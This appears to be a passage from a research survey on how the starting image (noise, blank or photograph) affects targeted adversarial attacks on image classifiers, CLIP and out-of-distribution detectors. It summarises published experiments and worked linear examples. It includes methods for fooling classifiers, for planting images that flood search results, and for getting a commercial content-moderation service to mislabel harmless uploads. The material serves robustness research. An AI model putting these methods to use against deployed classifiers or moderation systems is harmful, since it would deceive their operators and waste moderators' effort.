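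The result for trucks is surprising because the network hadn't labelled any of the unaltered noise images as trucks. How often a class turns up in unaltered noise is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attack can reach it. For airplanes, success depended on the starting noise image, and about one in four worked. An attacker can draw a new image after each failure and will need about four attempts on average.

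Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were "overkill", though perhaps necessary on ImageNet. They also warned that their single step might succeed less often with more classes, because a step that raises the classifier's confidence in the target class can raise its confidence in another class even more. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so 75.3% is not a fair estimate for ImageNet.

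Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on noise so that it no longer classified any plain Gaussian noise image with more than 50% confidence, but a gradient step from noise could still fool it.

### Repeated steps from faint noise

Taking more steps can make up for an unfavorable sample of starting noise. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) attacked two small networks that classify digits in photographs of house numbers. They started from Gaussian noise and repeated gradient steps for each of the ten digits until the network's confidence reached 100%. This succeeded for every digit on both networks.

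The noise was faint, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the training images. After the team's preprocessing, which subtracts each image's average brightness, the starting images look more like grainy grey rectangles than television static. The experiment is therefore evidence about near-blank starts as much as about noise.

The two networks differed only in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The final images clearly showed the target digits when the network was trained with weight decay, but on the other network only some digits were faintly visible and much of the noise remained. Both attacks succeeded completely from the same kind of start, so how the final images looked depended heavily on the classifier.

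### Drawing digits on a black image

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ran a gradient-based attack on a LeNet digit classifier, starting from a completely black image. The attack used their adversarial saliency map, which ranks pixels by how much changing them would help the attacker.

For each pixel, the attack calculates how brightening it would change the target digit's score and the total score of the other nine digits. It then picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target's score while lowering the others' total, and turns both white. It repeats these steps until the classifier returns the target digit.

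Papernot and colleagues use pairs of pixels because few single pixels both raise the target's score and lower the other digits' scores. In their example, the first pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other digits, so it fails the test because it would slightly raise the other digits' scores. The second pixel has slopes of −0.5 and −6, and fails because it would lower the target's score. Together they have slopes of 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes.

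Starting from black, the attack produced one image for each digit from 0 to 9. Papernot and colleagues could clearly recognise the target digit in the images for 0, 2, 3 and 5. With only one black image and ten digits, these ten runs cover every case of starting from black on this network. They don't show how often the attack would work on other networks.

The same attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts from real handwritten digits, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average. But those attempts could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, so the difference between 97.10% and ten out of ten from black isn't evidence that black is a better start.

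Starting from black does suit this particular attack. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so a black image is just the background without a digit, and the attack can brighten any pixel. Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that darkens pixels. It succeeded 64.7% of the time from real digits, but it couldn't start from a black image because every pixel is already at its lowest value.

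### One image for many captions

More recent models often match pictures with text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used example, turns a picture and a caption into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The highest possible score is 1, but even a well-matched picture and caption usually score about 0.3.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that match many captions at once. Success here means getting a higher score than the pictures that really belong to those captions. Someone could insert such an image into a searchable collection, where it would come up first for many unrelated searches. The loss for an image x and a set of captions C is

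L(x) = −min s(x, c), taken over all captions c in C

where s is the matching score. Lowering this loss means raising the worst score in the set, so the search can't succeed by matching a few captions very well and ignoring the rest.

Freiberger and colleagues used three search methods, each with its own start:

- Gradient descent began from a random image and ran for 1,000 steps with no distance limit.
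- An evolutionary search, which needed only CLIP's scores, began from a random Gaussian vector. The decoder of an image-generating model, Stable Diffusion, turned each vector into a picture.
- PGD began from an existing picture and ran for 1,000 steps with a budget of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale.

They first targeted the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. In a second test, they targeted 25 ImageNet classes and counted how many real photographs of those classes scored lower than the crafted image.

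| Method | Start | Scores for the ten artworks | Real photographs beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Random image | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% |
| Evolutionary search | Random vector | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% |
| PGD, budget 15 | Existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% |

The real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, and an unaltered noise image scored no more than 0.18 for any title. Gradient descent therefore turned a random image that matched the titles very poorly into one that matched much better than the artworks did.

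The evolutionary search did worst even though it had far more queries. For the artworks, it tested about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or about 558,000 images. But it had no gradients and could only produce images that its decoder could generate. These limits are more likely reasons for its lower scores than its random starting vector.

Only PGD had to keep its result close to the starting image, and it worked poorly when Freiberger and colleagues reduced this distance limit to 10 or less. PGD's lower scores therefore don't show that an existing picture is a worse start than noise.

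## Why can an attack without a distance limit start almost anywhere?

An attack without a distance limit can start almost anywhere because the images a classifier assigns to any one class are spread through most of the space of possible images, so a search can usually find one from any starting image. For a linear classifier, a short calculation proves that the starting image does not affect the best result. For neural networks, the evidence is mostly experimental, and there are exceptions.

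### A linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has two classes. The margin of the target class is its logit minus the other class's logit, and the classifier calculates it as a weighted sum of the pixel values:

m(x) = w·x + b

Here x holds the pixel values, each between 0 and 1, w holds one weight per value, and b is a constant. The classifier outputs the target class when the margin is above zero.

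The attacker gets the highest possible margin by setting every value with a positive weight to 1 and every value with a negative weight to 0. The margin is then b plus the sum of the positive weights, whatever the starting image. The gradient is w everywhere, so a gradient attack pushes each value in the same direction from every start and ends at the same image. If that image has a negative margin, the attack fails from every start.

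If an attack can change each pixel value by at most ε, it does best to shift each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The final margin is the starting image's margin plus this gain, so the starting image can now determine whether the attack succeeds.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the gain grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. An image with 150,528 values allows 49 times the gain of one with 3,072 if the average weight is the same size. They tested their single-step attack on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, the attack is provably the best possible within the ε limit. With an ε of 0.25, it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

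### A worked example

An invented linear classifier takes 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values. Half of its weights are 0.1, the other half are −0.1, and its bias, b, is −6. If an attack can change each value by at most 8/255, it can raise the margin by at most 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. Without a limit, the highest possible margin is 1,536 × 0.1 − 6, or 147.6.

The attacker tries three starting images, whose margins are also invented. The last column halves every weight, which cuts the largest gain to 4.8, but keeps the starting margins the same for simplicity.

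| Start | Starting margin | Best margin, no limit | Best margin, budget 8/255 | Same budget, halved weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −4 | 147.6 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey | −6 | 147.6 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Photograph | −10 | 147.6 | −0.4 | −5.2 |

With a distance limit and the original weights, the attack succeeds from noise and grey but fails from the photograph. When the weights are halved, it succeeds only from noise. Without a limit, halving the weights lowers the best margin to 70.8, but the attack still succeeds easily from all three starts.

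Requiring a minimum confidence can also change how many starting images work. A margin of 3.6 corresponds to 97% confidence and a margin of 5.6 to 99.6%, so an attacker who needs 99% would succeed only when starting from noise, even with the original weights.

The shade of the blank image matters too. A black image has the same starting margin as the grey one, because its pixel values are all zero and only b is left. But black pixels can't get darker, so the attacker can use only the positive weights. This halves the gain from 9.6 to 4.8, and the budgeted attack fails.

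With more than two classes, the target class must score higher than every other class, so its margin is the smallest of several linear functions. This makes the margin concave, so it has no local peaks below the highest one. Gradient ascent with small enough steps therefore still reaches the best margin from any starting image.

### Networks made of linear pieces

Many neural networks consist of linear pieces. As long as a small change to the image doesn't switch any relu (the step that turns negative values into zero) on or off, the logits change linearly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe how relus divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constant. The linear calculation holds within a region, but when the search crosses into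 another, the weights change and the new gradient may lead somewhere less useful.

Hein and colleagues also proved that these networks become extremely confident far from their training data. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex. Inside that region, the logits change at constant but different rates, so one eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin and the confidence in its class approaches 100%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is very likely for a normally trained network.

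This theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't go above 1. It also guarantees only that some class will get high confidence, and that class may not be the one the attacker wants.

To test the idea on actual networks, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until the network was 99.9% confident in some class, then clipped the values back to the range from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, and the network still gave 99.9% of the clipped images more than 95% confidence. At that factor, clipping turns every value above about 0.12 into 1, so a typical clipped image is mostly white. The experiment shows that high confidence far from the training data is also common among valid images, which the proof does not establish.

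### How far each class extends

A targeted attack can succeed only if it can reach the chosen class from the starting image. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured how large a region of the input space each class takes up. They started from a photograph of a class other than the target and picked random directions, each a fixed pattern of changes to all the pixels. Gradient descent could change the photograph only by adding combinations of these patterns. They recorded how many directions the search needed to reach 50% confidence in the target class.

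This test is based on geometry. In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost always miss each other, but a random line and plane almost always meet. In general, two random flat subspaces almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. So if a search with d random directions reliably hits a class region in a space of D dimensions, the region behaves as if it had about D − d dimensions.

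A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that an attacker could change, so D is 3,072. On a ResNet classifier for these images, all ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class. Fort and colleagues also mention that drawing the starting point from different distributions had no effect.

The rule for flat subspaces is a theorem, but class regions aren't flat. For irregular shapes, Fort and colleagues use Gordon's theorem, under which a random slice will probably miss a region that looks small from the starting point. Frequent hits therefore suggest a large region. The hit rate is an empirical result from particular networks, and the regions in this study could include inputs outside the valid pixel range.

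Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran a version much closer to an attack. They started from uniform noise, kept all pixel values valid and used gradient ascent until the classifier had more than 90% confidence in the target class. There was no distance limit. They repeated this many times for each class and calculated how widely the finished images were spread, using the participation ratio:

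d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the images along one of their principal directions. The value of d ranges from 1, when the images vary along only one direction, to 3,072, when they vary equally along all 3,072.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, d was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, at a confidence threshold of 80%. The result was similar for CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and d was about the same for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

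Uniform noise is itself spread almost evenly over all 3,072 directions, so if each search moves only a short way, the finished images will have a high participation ratio simply because the starting images did. The participation ratio of 3,060 is therefore better evidence that the class has images near most noise starts than it is of the region's overall shape. The closeness of those images is also more useful for understanding where an attack can start.

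The squared L2 distance between the starting noise and the finished image was close to zero for standard networks. It rose to about 600 for the hardest classes on adversarially trained networks, whose training includes attacked images so that small changes no longer alter their predictions. Two unrelated noise images are about 512 apart on this scale, so for those classes the search had to replace the starting image almost completely.

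Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the truck class, starting from photographs of other things. In networks where the truck class was far from noise, it was also far from photographs, though the distance from photographs was consistently slightly smaller. This agrees with Rezaei and Liu's experiment, in which faces worked slightly better than random input.

### Near-copies of any photograph

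A class region can also come very close to photographs of completely different things. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed a photograph of a goose towards one of a terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would have altered the classifier's confidence in "goose", then added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still labelled it a goose with high confidence.

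They repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each. On the standard ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from the target photographs by a root-mean-square average of only 0.008 per pixel value, or about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The model's average confidence in the original class was 96% along the straight line from the first photograph to the final picture. An attacker who wants "goose" could therefore start from almost any photograph, and there would be an image nearby that the model classifies as "goose".

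It is less clear how the images that attacks find from different starts relate to one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines between ordinary targeted adversarial examples and real photographs of the target class, and confidence in that class fell to almost zero along the way. But Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that nearly straight paths generally connect inputs with similar predictions, including synthetic ones, so a slightly bent path may work where a straight one fails. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar pattern for photographs of ships. 89% of the straight lines between them stayed within the "ship" class, and routes of several lines connected every pair.

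*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends these tests from paths to two-dimensional patches, which can fill in a closed loop of same-label images. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that each class forms one connected region in certain networks. The proof covers networks whose layers are no wider than the input and whose activation function can produce any real number, which rules out ordinary ReLU. Even when a region is connected, a gradient search that starts outside it may fail to reach it.

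### Do different starts lead to the same picture?

On most classifiers they don't. Two searches can both reach the target class and still produce pictures that look like their respective starting images.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. In one experiment, they started from photographs and noise and maximised the activation of a single neuron in the layer just before the output, which is close to what Rezaei and Liu's attack does. On standard networks, the activation was easy to make large, but the resulting images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. On adversarially trained networks, maximising a given neuron produced the same kind of recognisable content from every starting image.

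The same difference appeared when they tried to match all the activations in that layer to those of a chosen photograph. With the adversarially trained network, the result looked like the chosen photograph whatever the starting image, but with the standard network it often looked more like the starting image.

This convergence is only approximate. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained network to generate pictures of a chosen class. The optimisation has no randomness, so they started each picture from a different random image and got varied, realistic pictures of the same class. However, they limited how far the search could move from its start, which would have preserved some of the differences between the starting images.

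Salvatore and colleagues set no limit on how far an attack could move from its starting image. On one of their most robust networks, the attack turned noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but for most other classes and networks the resulting images still looked like noise.

How a search changes pixels also affects what the picture looks like. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces recognisable pictures from models like CLIP by optimising an image at several resolutions at once. Whether the finished picture looks like noise is therefore weak evidence of whether noise was a good start.

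### When the start can still matter

The search can stall if the gradient is zero. Suppose the margin is relu(s) − 1, where s is a weighted sum of the pixels. If s is −2 at the start, the relu outputs zero, and a small change to any pixel leaves it at zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. From a start where s is 0.5, the same attack can raise s above 1 and succeed. Real networks have many neurons, so a zero gradient at the start is less likely, but some defences produce gradients that are tiny or misleading. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with this problem because sampling from them would have taken much more computing.

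A blank starting image can cause a different problem. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so most positions in a uniform image give identical responses. If the gradients are also identical, each step changes every pixel by the same amount and the image stays uniform. Slight noise breaks this symmetry, which is why Nguyen and colleagues added some to the ImageNet mean. Image edges and any layers that treat positions differently also break it. Rezaei and Liu's blank start nearly always worked, so the symmetry is often harmless.

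Unlike the linear classifier, a network can also have local peaks, where the confidence is still below the attacker's threshold but every small change lowers it. A different start may avoid the peak. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum, or switch to the Adam optimiser, to reach 90% confidence on adversarially trained networks. They tested 18 networks with ten classes each and could not complete the search for two of the 180 combinations of network and class, both on adversarially trained networks. These failures don't show whether a different kind of start would have helped.

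The start can also matter if the attacker has only a few steps. If each step in the worked example changes every pixel value by 1/255, it raises the margin by about 1.2. If we ignore pixels already at 0 or 1, the attack needs 4 steps to succeed from noise, 5 from grey and 9 from the photograph. With a limit of 5 steps, only the attack from the photograph would fail.

The clearest exception is a classifier whose training targets unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal confidence to every class on noise images. In one version, they used the noise images themselves. In a stronger version, called ACET, they searched near each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident and trained on that image instead.

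The table shows the average highest class confidence on CIFAR-10, where an even split between the ten classes would give 10%. The attack on noise could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Noise | Noise after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Trained on noise images | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| ACET | 10.0% | 11.2% |

Training on noise alone barely helped against the attack, but with ACET, the attack found almost no high-confidence images near the noise. Attacks that started from test photographs, with a smaller budget of 0.1, still reached an average confidence of 63.3% on the ACET network, so a photograph was a much better starting point than noise for attacking that network.

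An attack without a distance limit could move more than 0.3 away from the noise, where ACET doesn't guarantee low confidence. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise and clipped it, the ACET network for CIFAR-10 gave more than 95% confidence to 3.4% of the images, but the one for house numbers did so for 50.2%. An attacker who starts from noise would still have to cross an area where the confidences are nearly flat and the gradients give little guidance.

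*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) describes targeted attacks that start from out-of-distribution images and stay within L2 distance limits. Networks with ordinary adversarial training became overconfident in the target class, while networks also trained on attacked out-of-distribution images gave more reasonable confidences.

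## What changes when the result must stay close to the starting image?

With a distance limit, the kind of starting image can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) ran one attack with the same budget from six kinds of image. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, it reached the target class from 5.1% of handwritten digits, 22.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs and 87.9% of noise images. Against an ImageNet network with a different defence, however, the attack succeeded far less often from noise than from any kind of photograph.

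Under a perturbation budget, images that start closer to the target class have an advantage, roughly as they would on a linear classifier. In most of these experiments the starting image is also the source image, so replacing it moves the whole region that the attack may search.

### One attack, six kinds of start

Sehwag and colleagues studied classifiers that receive images from outside their classes. For example, a traffic-sign classifier on a real road is also shown logos and advertisements. Earlier attacks had mostly altered images from the classifier's own training or test data, and developers had designed defences against those attacks.

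Sehwag and colleagues took starting images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST and VOC12, another collection of labelled photographs. They added 10,000 photographs from a website that supplies random pictures, and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise with a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Sehwag and colleagues ran targeted PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps, starting exactly at the chosen image. The target was either a random class other than the one the network already predicted, or the "least likely" class, the one with the lowest confidence. An attempt succeeded if the network returned the target label, at any confidence. The two loss functions they tried gave similar results. The figures below are for cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the target class.

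The first experiment attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network. As the perturbation budget grew towards 8, the success rate quickly reached 100% from nearly every kind of starting image. A smaller budget might have revealed differences between the kinds that tied at 100%.

### The same attack on an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training with a budget of 8 trains the classifier on the most damaging version of each training photograph that PGD can find within that budget. It never trains the classifier on images within 8 of a noise image or of a picture from another collection.

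The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, again with a budget of 8. The second column is the network's average confidence in its prediction before the attack.

| Starting images | Confidence before attack | Success, random target | Success, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 81% | 5.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 93% | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 74% | 44.9% | 4.9% |
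| Internet photographs | 74% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 photographs | 75% | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 52% | 87.9% | 7.1% |

When the target class was chosen at random, attacks that started from unfamiliar photographs succeeded about twice as often as those that started from the network's own test photographs, and attacks that started from noise succeeded nearly four times as often. Except for the digits, the less confident the network was about a type of starting image before the attack, the easier it was to move those images into another class. The network was less confident about the digits than about its own test photographs, but the digits were the hardest to move.

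The attack succeeded more often from noise images than from CIFAR-10 photographs at both budgets, but the ratio between the success rates was much larger at the smaller budget. At a budget of 1, the attack succeeded from 11.0% of noise images and 1.3% of photographs, a ratio of more than eight. At a budget of 16, the rates were 100% and 65.6%, a ratio of about 1.5. Someone who tested this network only at 16 would conclude that the starting image matters moderately, while someone who tested it only at 1 would conclude that the attack hardly ever works from anything but noise.

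### A different classifier, a different order

Sehwag and colleagues repeated the attack on four other defended networks. The next table gives the attack's success rates for random targets. "Provable" training means calculating an upper bound on the damage any attack within a given budget can do, and training the network to lower that bound. Budgets for the MNIST networks are on a 0 to 1 scale, so 0.3 is about 77 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

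| Starting images | MNIST, adversarial training, budget 0.3 | MNIST, provable training, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, provable training, budget 8 | ImageNet, logit pairing, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.6% | 67.2% | 15.1% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2% | 72.1% | 23.4% | 99.4% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 58.4% | 19.8% | 100.0% |
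| VOC12 photographs | 99.3% | 68.7% | 26.4% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 79.0% | 29.1% | 48.5% |

The first column has the largest gap in the study. Adversarial training protected the MNIST network almost completely when the attack started from a digit, but gave almost no protection when it started from anything else. Attacks that started from ordinary photographs worked nearly as well as those that started from noise, so the effect isn't specific to noise.

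De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, offer a partial explanation. They first studied very wide networks with random weights, before any training. They proved that the nearest image with a different label is, with high probability, at least about 1/√n of the original image's length away, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of pixel values, and an image's length is its distance from an all-black image. The guarantee depends on the length and not on what the picture shows, so a photograph and a noise image of equal length get the same one. (An all-black image has a length of zero and gets no guarantee.)

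De Palma and colleagues then trained networks to sort images into two classes, such as odd and even digits. Training on MNIST brought the boundary between the classes closer to random images but left its distance from the digits about the same. Training on CIFAR-10 brought the boundary closer to both random images and CIFAR-10 images. So even ordinary training can change the boundary's distance from familiar and unfamiliar images by different amounts, and this seems to happen more easily with MNIST, where every digit has the same black background. Adversarial training presumably increases the difference by pushing the boundary further from the digits.

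The last column of the table reverses the order. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to a photograph and an attacked version of it. Other researchers had already shown that PGD defeats this defence if it takes more steps, and the success rates of 99% or more from photographs are consistent with this. The network was effectively undefended, yet the attack reached the target from fewer than half of the noise images, with an average confidence of only 45% when it succeeded.

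Here too, a network's confidence before the attack is a useful clue to how well the attack will work. The logit-pairing network was more confident about plain noise (41%) than about any of the other starting images (14% to 30%), and the attack did worst when it started from noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was least confident about noise, and the attack did best from there. The pattern fails on the adversarially trained MNIST network, which was 92% confident about noise even though attacks starting from noise succeeded every time.

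The ranking of starting images was different again for two defences that reject suspicious images. Feature squeezing smooths an image and reduces its number of colours, then checks whether the classifier's output changes. On an ImageNet network with this defence, Sehwag and colleagues' attacks succeeded from at least 85% of photographs of each kind, 25.0% of noise images and 3.12% of digits. Smoothing changes noise far more than photographs, which may be why few attacks from noise succeeded. MagNet compares an image with a reconstruction from a network trained on familiar images. On MNIST, it stopped every attack from noise and at least 98% of attacks from photographs, but 32.3% of attacks from digits succeeded. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one for adversarial training on the same dataset.

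### Why noise fails for the least likely target

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks that started from noise succeeded 87.9% of the time with random targets and 7.1% with the least likely target. The success rate for attacks that started from internet photographs fell much less, from 46.3% to 12.2%, so photographs worked better than noise for the least likely target.

One possible explanation is that all the noise images behave much alike. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a random target is never the class the network already predicts, which leaves nine. Suppose the attack can reach the same eight of these classes from any noise image, but hardly ever the ninth. It would then succeed for 8/9 of random targets, or 88.9%, and nearly always fail for the least likely class. The observed success rates are 87.9% for random targets and 7.1% for the least likely class. In a second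 set of results from Sehwag and colleagues for the same network, they are 88.6% and 6.1%.

The results at the other budgets also fit this pattern. At a budget of 1, attacks from noise succeeded 11.0% of the time, close to one class in nine (11.1%). At 16, they succeeded 100% of the time for both random and least likely targets, so every class was within reach. On the MNIST network with provable training, attacks from noise succeeded 79.0% of the time for random targets, close to seven classes in nine (77.8%), and 0% of the time for the least likely targets.

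This is only an inference from the totals that Sehwag and colleagues report, and they don't propose it themselves. It fits badly in at least one case, the CIFAR-10 network with provable training, whose 29.1% lies between two ninths and three ninths. But there is some direct support from the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which gave unaltered noise images an average confidence of 97% in a single class and so put nearly all of them in that class. For unaltered ImageNet photographs, the highest average for any class was 29%. It is not very surprising that a classifier treats noise images alike, because each contains thousands of independent random values, and any average over many of them is almost the same from one image to the next.

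If the explanation is right, the 87.9% success rate is much less reliable than the number of test images suggests. Unlike a thousand photographs, which are all different starting points, a thousand noise images may be closer to a single starting point with nine possible targets. The success rate then depends on which classes happen to lie near that point. Retraining the network could move one or two classes out of reach and cut the rate to 78% or 67%. A breakdown by target class would show whether this is the case.

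### Digits as a stand-in for a blank image

MNIST digits, which are mostly black, were the closest these experiments came to a blank starting image, and they were the worst starting images for both CIFAR-10 networks in the tables. Even with a budget of 16, the attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded from only 11.9% of digits, and it never succeeded for the least likely target.

The black background may be partly responsible, because black pixels can only get brighter, as in the linear example. A mid-grey image wouldn't have this problem, but the results on digits don't show how well an attack starting from one would work.

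Digits are a weak proxy even for a plain black image, because they have thick white strokes with sharp edges. The network responds strongly to these strokes, and a change of 8 can't remove them. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the digits' particular structure explains the low success rates. Those low rates don't hold for every network, since the attack on the logit-pairing network succeeded from 98.8% of digits.

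An experiment with real blank images would be easy to run, but each shade provides only one image. On a ten-class network, an all-black starting image has nine possible target classes, so it gives only nine results. An experimenter would need to test several networks to get a meaningful percentage.

### What does a distance limit mean for noise?

The limit on changes preserves the content of a photograph. A noise image has no content to preserve, and it still looks like noise after a change of 80.

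Sehwag and colleagues give a second reason for keeping the limit, the one that applies to noise. A fixed budget measures how close images of the target class lie to a given kind of start. The 87.9% success rate therefore shows that, on this network, an image with the target label lies within 8 per pixel value for most noise images and most targets. It doesn't estimate what an attacker who starts from noise could achieve, because that attacker can change pixel values by more than 8. Sehwag and colleagues point out that relaxing the limit would raise the success rate, and on this network a budget of 16 was enough for 100%.

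Giving noise and photographs the same budget allows a fair geometric comparison, but it puts an attacker who starts from noise at a disadvantage, since that attacker has no need to stay close to the starting image. The 48.5% figure for the logit-pairing network therefore understates what an attacker can achieve from noise.

Some attackers need to preserve the starting image's content. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service from Clarifai, which sorts images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". Their hypothetical attacker wastes human moderators' time by uploading harmless pictures that the service flags as objectionable, so the attack mustn't add anything objectionable to the pictures. The researchers started from ten digits, ten small pictures of clothing and ten images of Gaussian noise, all of which the service initially labelled "safe".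 Using only the service's confidence scores, the attack got each of the 30 images classified as each of the other four classes, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7. Noise worked as well as the other starting images, though ten images of each kind are too few to reveal a small difference.

### One perturbation for a thousand images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, compared noise with photographs in a more demanding attack on an undefended network. A multi-attack looks for a single perturbation P that works on many images at once, sending each one to its own target class. The loss is the average over all n images:

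L(P) = (1/n) Σᵢ CE( f(Xᵢ + P), yᵢ )

Here Xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ is its target, f is the classifier and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The search changes only P, so a pixel change that helps one image may hurt another.

Fort attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, starting from 1,024 enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs with random targets from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a second version, Fort replaced the photographs with noise images that had the same mean and standard deviation. After 200 steps, about as many noise images as photographs had reached their targets, and the same was true at any given perturbation size. Fort judged this by eye from two runs of each type, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

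Fort's attack had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, which ended up larger than the usual limit of 8. But Fort measured the perturbation as it grew, so the curves show how many images the attack would have succeeded on under any chosen limit. They suggest that on an undefended network, noise and photographs are about equally close to other classes.

A rough calculation indicates that each image, whether noise or photograph, must have an enormous number of separate class regions around it. If a random perturbation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving one image to a given class, the same perturbation has a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of moving 100 images to 100 chosen classes. Yet Fort could attack about 160 images at once with complete success. This is a toy model, since a search that follows gradients doesn't pick perturbations at random, but it makes the equal results less surprising.

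Fort's result also limits how alike noise images can be to a network. One shared perturbation sent about a hundred noise images to a hundred different classes, but it would have sent them all to the same class if the network responded to them identically. In another test, Fort added different noise to copies of a single photograph and found that, with enough noise, the copies were as easy to separate as unrelated pictures. So noise images can differ a good deal in how they respond to a particular perturbation on an undefended network. On a defended network, an attack may still be able to reach the same classes from each of them, and the calculation with ninths requires only that.

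### Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar images

Some systems try to reject out-of-distribution images before classifying them, usually by discarding any image on which the classifier has low confidence. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack on this method that makes small changes to an out-of-distribution image until the classifier is confident and the system accepts it.

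Sehwag and colleagues attacked two such detectors for CIFAR-10, each set to accept 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 test images. With a budget of 16 and a DenseNet network, the first detector, ODIN, missed at least 97% of the attacked photographs and 99.8% of the attacked digits but only 4.2% of the attacked noise. When they used ODIN on the wide residual network instead, with the same dataset and kind of noise, it missed close to 100% of the attacked noise.

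The second detector uses a classifier trained to be unsure about artificial outliers. With a budget of 16, it missed 45% to 48% of photographs, 21.9% of noise images and 5.2% of digits. Removing the limit didn't bring the miss rate close to 100%, which Sehwag and colleagues suspect was because the network's gradients were uninformative.

Later studies score detectors by AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. An AUC of 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. An attack on the unfamiliar images tries to raise the confidence they get, so a lower AUC means a more successful attack. The attack can raise confidence in any class, which is easier than reaching a chosen one.

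*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a very small budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack lowered the AUC from 84.3% to 13.0% when it started from photographs in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, but only from 90.8% to 56.4% when it started from uniform noise. The starting image can therefore affect the result on an undefended network too, if the budget is small enough.

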